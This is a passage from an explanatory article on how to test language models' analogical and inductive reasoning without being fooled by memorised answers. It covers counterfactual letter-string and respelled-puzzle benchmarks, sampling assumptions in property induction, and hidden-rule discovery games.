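The evidence that trouble with counting explains GPT-4's errors is weaker. The prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning first when it had code, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. The ten problems that involved extending a sequence by two places are stronger evidence, because GPT-4 got nine wrong without using code to find the size of the step and got the tenth right after using it. But that is only ten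 problems, and counting is a less obvious obstacle in Lewis and Mitchell's one-place problems, where GPT-4 could nearly always name a letter's neighbours.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved the gap for the missing number in digit matrices from the bottom right corner, where it always is in the originals, to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's was 72% on the originals and 77% with the gap moved. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's.

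Poor counting does not easily explain this result, since GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions when asked. A gap in the last position may have been easier for a language model to fill because doing so continues the text. The prompt asked for only the answer, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test step-by-step prompts or models trained to reason at length. So the result shows that GPT-4's quick answers depended on a familiar layout, but not whether it could have solved the changed puzzles by reasoning at more length before answering.

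The same study found that the gap between people and models on letter-string problems shrank as the problems became harder. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 averaged 45%. On problems with three added complications, the averages were 26% and 20%. A test that is too hard for both people and models will therefore hide the difference between them.

### Respelling linguistics puzzles

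Letter strings are artificial, and the possible rules are few. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to richer puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver has to infer the language's rules from these examples and then translate new ones, whereas the invented-language study by Zimmerman and colleagues stated its rules in plain English.

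A model that already knows the language in a puzzle can answer without working out the rules from the examples. For instance, GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh even when the researchers had removed the information needed to work out the translation. They therefore replaced letters and letter combinations throughout each puzzle, which made the words unrecognisable but preserved the patterns.

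Random replacement could destroy the pattern that the solver has to find. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, so *şeker* (sugar) becomes *şekersiz*. If a respelling swaps e with o and i with u, *şekersiz* becomes *şokorsuz*, and the ending still follows the rule. If it swaps only e with o, *şekersiz* becomes *şokorsiz*. Vowels that belong together in Turkish, and in many solvers' expectations, would then take different endings. To avoid such problems, experts wrote a separate set of permitted replacements for each puzzle.

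The benchmark has 82 puzzles with up to six respellings each, or 6,995 small questions in total. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, where 1 is perfect, but no model scored above 0.48 on the respelled ones. GPT-5 had the top score but got only 31% on the hardest level.

The researchers also removed essential information from the prompts to measure how well models could do without reasoning from the examples. GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the original puzzles but 0.02 on the respelled ones, so respelling had removed most of its ability to answer from prior knowledge alone.

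Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers. The researchers also randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six fairly easy puzzles. Performance was 5.7% lower on the respelled versions, probably because strange spellings are harder to work with, and some of the models' drop may have the same cause. A tester can subtract the human drop from the model's only if people and models attempted comparable puzzles, and these six were much easier than most of the benchmark.

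Respelling also lowered scores on puzzles from the 2025 competition that had not been published when the models were tested, so the models could not have remembered them. Knowledge of the languages can explain the drops, which were larger for languages with more text available. A counterfactual task can therefore show that a model relies on general knowledge, even if it has never seen the test.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

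Most of the models in the letter-string dispute answered immediately. Newer models usually write out a long chain of reasoning first, which lets them look up positions in a list without running code. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these newer models the reordered-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 problems at each step size.

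| Model | One place (%) | Two places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. Four of the five models beat that average, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes, so the strongest models no longer trail people on this task. Reasoning effort also matters, since GPT-5.4 scored 89% on the one-place problems at its low setting.

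The weaker models had particular trouble correcting a letter that was out of place. On two-place problems of this kind, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. GPT-4 with code mostly followed a valid alternative rule on these problems. Long and colleagues did not check whether their models' errors followed such rules, so some of the low scores may reflect a reasonable choice of another rule.

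The high scores also call for caution because the problems all use one alphabet that has been public since 2023, and recent models may have trained on the problems or on papers about them. Long and colleagues also did not test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't directly show how much scores drop when the alphabet changes, although a model that scored 99% can't have dropped by more than about one point. A tester repeating the experiment should generate a new alphabet for every problem and include a matched problem in the ordinary alphabet.

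More reasoning raised scores on the respelled linguistics puzzles. Claude 3.7 scored 0.44 with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 at high effort and 0.13 at low effort. Even the best reasoning models that Khouja and colleagues tested scored lower on the respelled puzzles than on the originals. However, the strongest of those models, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and the letter-string results show how quickly such a gap can close.

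### When a drop points to memory

A model can do worse on a changed puzzle because its usual answer no longer works, or because the change made the puzzle harder. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) illustrates the second possibility. It reworded logic questions in more roundabout ways, and models' scores fell by 41% to 49% on average relative to the original questions. In one example, planets stood in for numbers (Venus for 2, Mars for 4, Jupiter for 6 and Saturn for 8). The pattern is the same, but the solver has to convert each name to a number first, which would make the question harder even for someone who had never seen the original.

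Sometimes the extra step is a sign of reliance on the familiar version. Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician who knows the tune as a pattern of intervals can start in any key. Another might recall the note in the usual key and then have to shift it, which is an extra step. If a model does worse in the unusual key because it uses the second method, the task is harder for it only because it learned the tune in one key.

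Comparing models with people helps to separate difficulty from memory, but it is not conclusive. People also learned the ordinary alphabet by heart, so their steady scores show that the changed puzzles are manageable for someone with the same habit. But people can run a finger along a printed alphabet, and a model that has to answer at once has no equivalent. The tester can give the model similar help, for example by numbering the letters in the prompt. If the drop in its scores then disappears, the model probably had trouble finding the letters' positions.

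Wrong answers are often the best evidence of whether a model is using the new rules or reciting a familiar answer. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 problems in the ordinary alphabet and 60 of 100 in a reordered one, and each of its 40 errors has only the last letter wrong. There are 25 possible wrong letters, so if the model were choosing among them at random, only one or two of the 40 would match the recited answer, the one that would be correct in the ordinary alphabet. If 30 match, the model is almost certainly falling back on the ordinary alphabet. If most of the errors are one place too far or too short in the new alphabet, the model is using the new order but miscounting. Lewis and Mitchell sorted a sample of errors by type, but their categories did not separate recited answers from other wrong ones.

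A score that doesn't drop can also be misleading. The changed convention may be common enough that the model has practised it, as with base 8, or the model may translate the puzzle back into its familiar form. Wu, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a logic problem about dogs rewritten to be about headphones. A model that remembers the original can replace "headphones" with "dogs" and give the stored answer. By this standard, turning hippos into dorvels is also only a superficial change. Changing the number base prevents this shortcut because the sums have different answers.

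## Choosing cases where the memorised finding gives the wrong answer

Published findings about property induction hold only under certain conditions. A test can use the exceptions, since property induction has no convention to change, as there is when a test of addition switches to base 9. Another supporting example usually strengthens an argument, for instance, but sometimes it should make a reasoner less confident. On these items, a model that recites the finding will answer differently from one that applies the principle behind it, so they control for memorisation better than items about invented animals do.

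The same approach works with the famous Monty Hall problem. A contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reverses the answer. In its version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep that the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only a 50% chance of doing so. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay.

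Several of the models that Avena and colleagues tested still answered "switch". Models averaged 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems and 96% on 50 textbook exercises. Some of that gap must exist because the counterintuitive problems are harder. But "switch" is the answer a model would remember from the original puzzle, so memory is a likely cause of that error.

### How someone chose the examples

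The answer to the Monty Hall problem depends on how the host chose which door to open. The strength of an inductive argument can likewise depend on how someone chose the examples.

Suppose an enzyme occurs either in dorvels and mippens only or in all four kinds of island animal, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone has a list of the kinds that have the enzyme, picks one at random, and reports that it is the dorvel. The chance of picking the dorvel is 1/2 if the list has two names and 1/4 if it has four. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence:

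P(all four | dorvel) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The person then picks again from the full list and gets the mippen. The chance of these two picks is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 with the short list and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 with the long one. The probability that all four kinds have the enzyme falls to (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/4), or 1/5. Two picks from a list of four names would often include a trasket or a lonfer, so their absence favours the short list. Psychologists call this preference for the smaller possibility the size principle.

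Now suppose the person picks from all the animals on the island, without regard to the enzyme, and then tests them. The chance of picking a dorvel is 1/4 whichever possibility is true, and the dorvel will test positive either way. This result is equally likely under both possibilities, so the probability stays at 1/2. It is still 1/2 after a mippen tests positive.

A sampling assumption is a reasoner's belief about how examples were chosen. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee describe two extremes: strong sampling, in which someone deliberately produces examples that have the property, and weak sampling, in which the choice of examples has nothing to do with the property.

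| Animals known to have the enzyme | Picked from those that have it | Picked without regard to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dorvel | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Dorvel, mippen | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Dorvel, trasket | 1 | 1 |

Each figure is the probability that all four kinds have the enzyme. Finding the enzyme in a trasket rules out the smaller possibility, so the last row is the same in both columns.

The similarity-coverage formula has no term for how the animals were chosen, so adding the mippen to the dorvel raises the strength from 0.55 to 0.60 in both cases. Its strengths are not probabilities, so only the direction of the change can be compared with Bayes' rule, which gives a fall in one case and no change in the other.

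The fall depends on there being only two possibilities. If a reasoner started with a 20% chance for a third, that only dorvels have the enzyme, and 40% for each of the others, the probability of "all four" would be 1/5 both before and after the mippen. The mippen would still make the pair more likely relative to all four, but it would also rule out the dorvel-only possibility, and the two effects would cancel. A tester should therefore state the possibilities in the prompt.

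### A two-by-two test

To turn this into a test, the tester varies both the second animal and the story of how someone chose it. One of the four versions might read:

> Four kinds of animal live on an island. Dorvels and mippens are close relatives, and so are traskets and lonfers. Either only dorvels and mippens have the enzyme K5, or all four kinds have it, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A museum has a box containing one card for each kind that has K5. A visitor draws a card at random, reads "dorvel" and puts it back. She draws again and reads "mippen". How likely is it that all four kinds have K5?

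In the other story, the box contains one card for every kind of animal on the island. After each draw, a laboratory tests the animal named on the card and finds K5. The remaining two versions replace "mippen" with "trasket". The tester also asks for the probability after the first card alone, to measure how much the second card changes it.

Putting the card back matters. If the visitor kept the first card, the probability after the mippen would be 1/7 instead of 1/5.

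The table shows how the second card should change the answer if a model uses each of four methods.

| Method | Mippen, K5 box | Mippen, full box | Trasket, K5 box | Trasket, full box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting "more examples are stronger" | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Reciting "another similar example weakens the case" | Fall | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Similarity-coverage formula | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
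| Bayes' rule, using the story | −0.13 | 0 | +0.67 | +0.50 |

Only the last method gives different answers for the two boxes. A model that recites "varied evidence is stronger" will prefer the trasket to the mippen in both stories, which is correct but uninformative. The trasket versions mainly check that the model has understood the problem. If the model doesn't conclude that all four kinds have K5, its answers about the mippen mean little.

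Each version needs its own conversation, because a model that sees both boxes side by side can tell that the difference between them matters.

A strong current model will probably treat this item as a probability exercise and calculate 1/5. That would show it can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies everything it needs, which is closer to deduction than to everyday induction. To find out whether a model considers the choice of examples without being led to it, the tester can remove the stated odds, mention the box only in passing, and ask for a rating. This version has no exact answer, so the tester can only compare the model's ratings between the two stories and with people's ratings.

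### How people respond to the story

People take the story into account. In *Leaping to conclusions*, Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016) told 538 people that grizzly bears produce a certain hormone and asked whether lions do too. They then told the participants that black bears also produce it and let them revise their answers.

One group heard that earlier players had chosen the extra facts to be helpful. Another group picked cards from a face-down deck. The researchers used filler questions to support each story. The card group, for example, also learned that some animals lacked a property, as would happen if nobody had chosen the facts.

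On a scale from 0 to 1, the second fact, about black bears, lowered the average rating for lions by 0.08 in the helpful group and raised it by 0.04 in the card group. Afterwards, 37% of the helpful group and 78% of the card group endorsed the conclusion about lions. The percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because many ratings were near the midpoint and the card group had started slightly higher. Still, both groups saw the same facts about bears, so a formula based only on similarity cannot explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions.

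When the extra animal was also similar to the one in the conclusion, the story made little difference. Ratings for gorillas rose in every group when people learned that chimpanzees, as well as orangutans, had a property. So the helpful story had not simply made people distrust additional examples.

Two more groups saw the fillers but got no information about how anyone had chosen the facts. Their responses fell between the other two. To describe such mixtures, Ransom and colleagues used a formula for the chance of seeing a particular example:

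chance = θ / (number of animals with the property) + (1 − θ) / (number of animals in total)

This applies to an animal that has the property, and θ is the probability that someone picked the example from the animals that have it. The best-fitting value for the helpful group was only 0.31. With that value, adding the mippen lowers the island probability from 0.43 to 0.37, instead of from 1/3 to 1/5. A tester should therefore expect a small effect in people and recruit enough of them to detect it.

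Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison for varied evidence in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*. The size principle can be extremely strong with real categories. Two animals picked at random from those with a property are almost 20,000 times as likely to be a dog and a wolf if only the 36 species of canine have it as they are if all 5,000 species of mammal do. Varied examples, such as a dog and a koala, rule out the small categories under either story about how the examples were chosen, so the story should matter mainly when the examples are alike.

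The experiment had 184 participants. One group heard that someone had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property. The other heard that a student had found the examples by opening a book at random pages. Participants then rated conclusions, such as that all mammals have the property, based on varied examples (dogs, rats and whales) or similar ones (rabbits, raccoons and squirrels).

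Varied examples had an advantage in both groups and, as predicted, the advantage was larger in the group that heard the deliberate story. Ratings averaged 5.23 out of 7 with the random story and 4.33 with the deliberate one. The island calculation gives the same pattern. The trasket's advantage over the mippen is 0.8 with the K5 box and 0.5 with the full box, and the average probability is higher with the full box. But about 30% of the people who heard the deliberate story showed little or no preference for varied evidence, so a model that shows none would still resemble some participants.

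Neither experiment used a story quite like the K5 box. A helpful person who knew that all four kinds had the enzyme would be unlikely to choose a dorvel and a mippen as examples, so a helpful choice should narrow people's conclusions even more than a random draw from the animals that have it. Ransom and colleagues say no one has yet shown whether a story about a random draw is enough to make an extra example weaken an argument. A tester who uses the box therefore needs new human data.

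The size principle can also be hard to reproduce in people. In 12 experiments that Molly Lewis and Michael Frank published in 2018, adults learned a new word from pictures. They were less willing to apply the word to other dogs after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) describes this effect as large in most conditions, but says it disappeared or reversed when people saw the three-example trials first. Giving each person only one version of an item avoids this problem but requires more participants.

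### When a cause explains the evidence

Causal knowledge can also lead people to answers that differ from the usual findings. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (Medin, Coley and colleagues, 2003) describes asking a tree expert which of two diseases was more likely to affect all trees. The expert first chose the disease found in river birches, because river birches catch diseases easily and "if one gets it they all get it." On the next question, the expert chose the disease found in ginkgos, because a disease that can infect such a resistant tree must be powerful. Both answers make sense, but neither depends on how typical the tree is.

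Medin and colleagues then tested students in the United States, Australia and Belgium with items that required only common knowledge. Robins and worms are more varied evidence about animals than robins and iguanas. But robins eat worms, so a substance found in both may have passed from the worms to the robins, which makes it less likely to occur in goldfish. On such items, students rated the less varied evidence 4.10 out of 9 on average and the more varied evidence 3.89.

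That difference is statistically significant but small. The less varied evidence had the higher average on six of nine items, and the difference was significant on only one of them. A tester therefore cannot treat "less varied" as the right answer to every such item, but the result suggests where to look for exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is stronger.

The enzyme item in the section on invented categories left out diet for this reason. To test causal reasoning, the tester can add that traskets eat dorvels and that the substance can pass from prey to predator. Finding the substance in both animals is then weaker evidence that lonfers have it. In a control version, traskets eat an unrelated insect instead. A model that uses the causal information should be less confident about all four animals in the first version than in the control, while a model that only recites the diversity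 finding should be equally confident in both.

### Sampling assumptions in language models

Apparently, no one has published a property-induction test of language models that varies both the examples and what the model is told about how they were chosen. Han and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 how the examples were chosen, which is one reason its failure on non-monotonicity is hard to interpret.

Two studies of the number game tested the size principle without changing the story. With Padmanabhan and colleagues' basic prompt, Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, while people accepted 24%. A model that accepts so many numbers can hardly show a preference for small categories, regardless of its assumption about how the examples were chosen. The researchers also built a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston should suggest Texas more than the whole United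 States. Answers to the basic prompt showed little sign of the size principle there either.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found almost the opposite problem in OpenAI's o1-mini, which rarely accepted any other number after seeing a single one. They compared its answers and people's answers with the predictions of several Bayesian models. The table gives the average distance between each Bayesian model's predictions and the answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

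| Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| With the size principle | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Choosing whatever makes the examples most probable | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last model always picks the smallest set that fits the examples, so o1-mini behaved as if it followed the size principle to an extreme. It might equally have tended to say no when there was little evidence. People's answers were slightly closer to the model without the size principle, but this doesn't show that they ignored it. When the researchers adjusted how much weight the full model gave to mathematical rules rather than ranges of numbers, the distance between its answers and people's fell to 0.30.

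The story stayed the same in both studies, so the results cannot distinguish a sampling assumption from a general tendency to give narrow or broad answers. The two-by-two test could, because a general tendency should affect both stories equally.

More recent work varies how evidence reaches a model, or asks the model to choose the evidence. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) compares how much a model revises a translation when a teacher deliberately corrects it and when the teacher accidentally reveals a different one. This measures how much the model trusts advice, not how far it extends a property. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) has language models teach instead. Most of them made choices similar to those of an ideal teacher who works out what the learner will conclude. A model that can do this may still fail to consider why someone else chose the examples it receives.

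### Testing a prediction nobody has published

The two-by-two test is also vulnerable to memorisation, because a model may have read the published finding on sampling assumptions, that similar examples narrow a conclusion when someone chose them for having the property. To reduce this risk, the tester can derive a prediction that nobody has published.

A formal model is useful here because it gives answers for situations no one has tried. For example, the tester could add a third possibility to the K5 item, that only dorvels have the enzyme, and make all three equally likely. The visitor draws from the K5 box as before.

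| Possibilities in the prompt | After the dorvel | After the dorvel and mippen |
|---|---|---|
| The pair, or all four | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Dorvels only, the pair, or all four | 1/7 | 1/5 |

The mippen makes "all four" less likely when there are two possibilities, but more likely when there are three, because it then rules out the dorvel-only possibility. A model that has learned that a similar example weakens the argument will get the three-possibility case wrong, and a model that has learned that more examples strengthen the argument will get the two-possibility case wrong. To get both right, a model has to work out which possibilities the new example affects.

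Before collecting data, the tester should search the literature for the prediction and check that no simpler rule leads to the same prediction. A published prediction, including one in a worked example, may be in the training data of later models.

The next step is to register the prediction by depositing a dated copy of the items, the expected results, the planned number of participants and the analysis. A public registration could enter training data, so the tester can use one of the registries that keep entries private until a chosen date, or publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Nobody can recover the document from the code, but anyone who later receives the document can check that it has not changed.

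The tester then collects the human data privately and tests the models before releasing anything. Participants may paste questions into a chatbot, so a supervised session is safer than an online one. The tester should test all the models within a short period, using services that agree not to train on users' inputs. After the results are released, later models may be trained on them, so the prediction offers much less protection against memorised answers.

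A model may still have learned Bayes' rule and the size principle from its training data. This is less of a problem than having memorised the result, because the model has to apply them to a case with no published answer. But success would not show that the model could have discovered either principle itself.

Predictions can also come from language models. In *Generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim studied cross-dative generalization, in which someone who hears a new verb in "she pilked me the ball" also uses it in "she pilked the ball to me". They trained models on speech addressed to children. After confirming that the models reproduced known patterns in children's language, they varied the sentences that introduced a new verb. The models extended the verb to the other construction more readily when, for example, the first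 phrase after it was short, definite or a pronoun. Misra and Kim proposed experiments to test whether children do the same.

This produces a prediction before any human result exists for a model to memorise. However, if a tester derives the prediction from a language model and then tests that model or a closely related one, its answers will almost certainly match the prediction. The prediction should come from a separate formal model, or from a language model that is not being tested.

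### When people do not behave as the theory predicts

A new prediction may be wrong about people. Medin and colleagues expected "humans and mosquitoes have a property, therefore oaks do" to seem weaker than the same argument with humans alone, because mosquitoes could have passed the property to humans but not to oaks. But students rated arguments with the added premise higher, at 4.19 out of 9 compared with 3.79. Only 20% mentioned the causal link when explaining their ratings, so many may not have thought of it. A tester who used the theory as the answer key would have given a low score to a model that agreed with these students.

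The theory may also apply less widely than it seems. In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that people extended a property less when the contrasting examples were more varied. Changing the sampling assumption did not change this effect, although it does change how people respond to varied examples of the property itself.

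Before giving up the theory, the tester should check whether participants believed the story. Ransom and colleagues had difficulty persuading people that the facts were random, because people normally expect examples to be chosen for a reason. After the test, the tester can ask participants whether the visitor could have drawn a card for an animal without K5. The tester can ask models the same question in a separate conversation. If most participants answer wrongly, the experiment has not tested the theory's prediction about people who believed the story.

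If participants understood the story and the prediction still failed, how to judge the models depends on what the prompt states. When it states the possibilities, their odds and the method of choosing, 1/5 is the correct answer whatever people say. A model that gives it has reasoned correctly but differs from people, and the tester should report both facts. When the prompt leaves the odds open, the calculation depends on assumptions that a sensible person may not share. Matching the theory is then not enough to make the model's answer correct, and the model may simply have learned the theory.

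A model that agrees with people where the theory fails is especially interesting, because neither the published theory nor the private data could have given it the answer. But a simple rule might still explain the match. A model that always favours more examples would have agreed with the students about the mosquitoes. The tester can check for this by including items where people's answers differ from the rule's. The registration should include these items and say how the tester will score the models if people do not behave as predicted, so that nobody chooses the answer key after seeing which models score best under it.

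## Hidden-rule tasks: generated games and secret test sets

A property-induction item gives the model all its evidence, but in a hidden-rule task, such as Wason's 2-4-6 task, the solver must discover an unstated rule from a few examples and often has to choose further examples to test. To get rules that a model has not seen, a tester can generate new ones with a program, or write some and keep them secret.

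### Replacing the 2-4-6 task

Models have almost certainly read the answer to the original task, "increasing numbers". They have probably also read the usual lesson, that people fail because they test only examples that fit their guess, when they should try to disprove it. A new rule makes the remembered answer useless, but a model can still apply the lesson.

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early replacement. It used 50 rules about three numbers, written as short Python functions. For each rule, a model could try up to 30 sets of three numbers, learning each time whether the set fitted, and then had one chance to state the rule. The answer had to be equivalent to the rule, so "x < y < z" was wrong for "x ≤ y ≤ z".

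The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules (28%). It made about 16 tests per rule, while OpenAI's o1-preview found 12 rules with only 8 tests per rule. DeepSeek-v2.5 made 27 tests per rule, but almost ten of those were repeats. To measure how useful the tests were, the researchers generated 2,000 candidate rules and crossed off those that each result ruled out. Some models eliminated many candidates in the first few tests and then stalled, while others started slowly but made better use of later tests. These models are long out of date, but the method would work with current ones.

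Banatt and colleagues argued that WILT needs no secret test set because every game starts with the same instructions and the model has to collect its own evidence. This holds only if the model hasn't seen the list of rules. A model that knows all 50 rules only has to tell them apart, and six yes-or-no tests could be enough if each one splits the remaining rules about evenly. The researchers planned to add generated rules, which would remove this shortcut.

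No number of tests can prove a rule of this kind. A solver who has confirmed "x < y < z" many times can't exclude "x < y < z, unless x is 12" and can only prefer the simpler rule. A tester who marks answers by trying them on random numbers has the same problem. With whole numbers from −99 to 100, the two rules disagree on fewer than 1 in 2,000 sets of three, so a check on 1,000 random sets would miss the difference about 62% of the time.

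### Tests inside and outside the guess

The remembered lesson is also less general than it sounds. A positive test is an example that fits the solver's current guess, and a negative test is one that does not. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that either kind can expose a wrong guess, depending on how the guess differs from the rule. Every guess and rule in this table fits 2, 4, 6.

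| Guess | Hidden rule | Problem with the guess | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 1, 2, 9 (outside the guess, gets a "yes") |
| Increasing numbers | Numbers going up by two | Too broad | 1, 2, 9 (inside the guess, gets a "no") |
| Even numbers | Increasing numbers | Too narrow in one way, too broad in another | 1, 2, 9 (outside, "yes") or 6, 4, 2 (inside, "no") |

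In Wason's task the usual guess is narrower than the rule, so only a negative test, which tries a case that doesn't fit the guess, can show that the guess is wrong. If the guess is broader than the rule, every case outside the guess also breaks the rule, so only a positive test, which tries a case that fits the guess, can reveal the error.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built games in which the first guess is usually too narrow. They replaced numbers with words from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. The hidden rule in each game is a general category, such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower category within it, such as "vertebrate". In one game, the items were a bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier.

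A player who sees these items may well guess "vertebrates". Proposing three fish or three frogs would get a "yes", because all vertebrates are animals. Proposing three insects would also get a "yes", which would show that the rule is broader than the guess. The player has 20 turns to propose items or announce an answer, and a wrong answer does not end the game.

The researchers could have made 17,905 games this way. They chose 100 that avoided the most obscure words and tested 12 models on them. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12% of games.

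Models that made more positive tests tended to find fewer rules, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. For GPT-5.2-Chat, 27% of tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between models in case stronger models simply do everything better. Models were still much less likely to find the rule in games with more positive tests.

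One weakness of the study is that each model provided its own feedback, with a second copy of the model, called the oracle, judging whether the proposed items fitted the rule. A person checked one test and one announced answer from each game, and most oracles were right 85% to 95% of the time. Games with a detected error were about as likely to succeed as the others. But an oracle that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten replies, and a check of one test would usually miss it. A tester could avoid most such mistakes by having a program look up the items in WordNet.

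Failed games often included guesses about spelling, such as guessing that all the items start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it failed. These guesses may have led it away from the answer, but failed games also tend to last longer, so it may have turned to spelling after running out of sensible ideas.

The choice of rules is a bigger problem for a tester worried about memory. The 100 games have only five possible answers: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. A model that had read the list could see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and answer "animal" without running any tests. Using all 17,905 games would raise the number of answers only to seven. The games also consistently favour negative tests, which the famous lesson recommends.

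A better generator would make the first guess too broad about as often as too narrow. On the island, for example, the tester could tell the model that dorvels have an enzyme and let it test one other kind of animal at a time. Suppose the model guesses that dorvels and mippens have it. If all four kinds do, the model can find its mistake only by testing traskets or lonfers, which are outside its guess. If only dorvels do, it has to test mippens, which are inside. A model that always tests outside its guess would find its mistake in the first case but not in the second.

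### Changing how models test

A tester can get better evidence about a model's choice of tests by changing that choice and observing the effect. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with generated number rules in *Failing to Falsify*. They had a language model write sets of four rules that all fit the same three numbers. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Any of the four could be the hidden rule, so the starting numbers do not reveal it. The model being tested then had 45 turns, and on each it stated a guess and tested three new numbers.

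The study covered eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because the researchers ran them with and without extended reasoning. With the basic instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the rule in 73% of 80 games.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In the first, they told the model to make its next set of numbers the opposite of the last in some respect. In the second, they asked it to find two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX does not. When a set broke the original rule, they told the model that the set was an example of MED instead of saying "no", which made it useful evidence about the second rule.

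Among the six models with extended reasoning, the prompts raised average success from 42% to about 56%. Among the five without it, the prompt about opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too much for models that had to answer immediately.

This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the choice of tests matters, but other things clearly matter too. Qwen3-32B found more rules with extended reasoning than without it (41% compared with 33%), even though it made fewer negative tests for every positive one (0.14 compared with 0.50). In Wason's original experiment, this ratio was 1.79 for students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

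These models had very probably read about the 2-4-6 task and its lesson, yet many of them improved when a prompt told them to test differently. Having read the lesson did not mean that they followed it. A newer model may apply it without prompting, so a tester can't assume that the lesson has no effect.

### Rules from a formal class

Language models tend to write rules that other language models would think of, such as rules about odd numbers, primes or signs. Jhaveri and colleagues checked for this and concluded that success reflected how well models explored, not how closely the rules matched their expectations. A tester can also draw rules at random from a mathematically defined class to avoid relying on an author's taste, as the 2025 benchmark InductionBench does with rules for rewriting strings of letters.

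A very small class of rules shows the advantage. Suppose strings contain only the letters a and b, and a rule replaces each letter with a or b depending on the letter itself and the one before it. Each letter is a or b and comes at the start, after an a or after a b, which makes six situations. The rule can produce either letter in each situation, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules.

The string "aabba" contains five of the six situations: a at the start, a after a, b after a, b after b, and a after b. The string "b" contains the sixth, b at the start. A model given the results for both strings has enough evidence to identify the rule, whereas in the 2-4-6 task nobody can say exactly when the evidence is sufficient. A model given only the result for "aabba" has two possible rules left, and the tester should not mark it wrong for choosing either.

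If the prompt describes the class, the model can find the rule by eliminating the other 63 rules, which is deduction. If the prompt leaves the class out, the model has to work out what kind of rule to look for. That is closer to ordinary induction, but the tester can no longer say that two strings are enough to identify the rule.

In both cases, random generation produces new rules, but the format and the kinds of rule stay the same, whether they concern odd numbers, WordNet categories or neighbouring letters. A developer could generate a million such games and train a model on them. The model would learn what kinds of rule to expect and which tests distinguish them, even if it had never seen the particular rules used to evaluate it.

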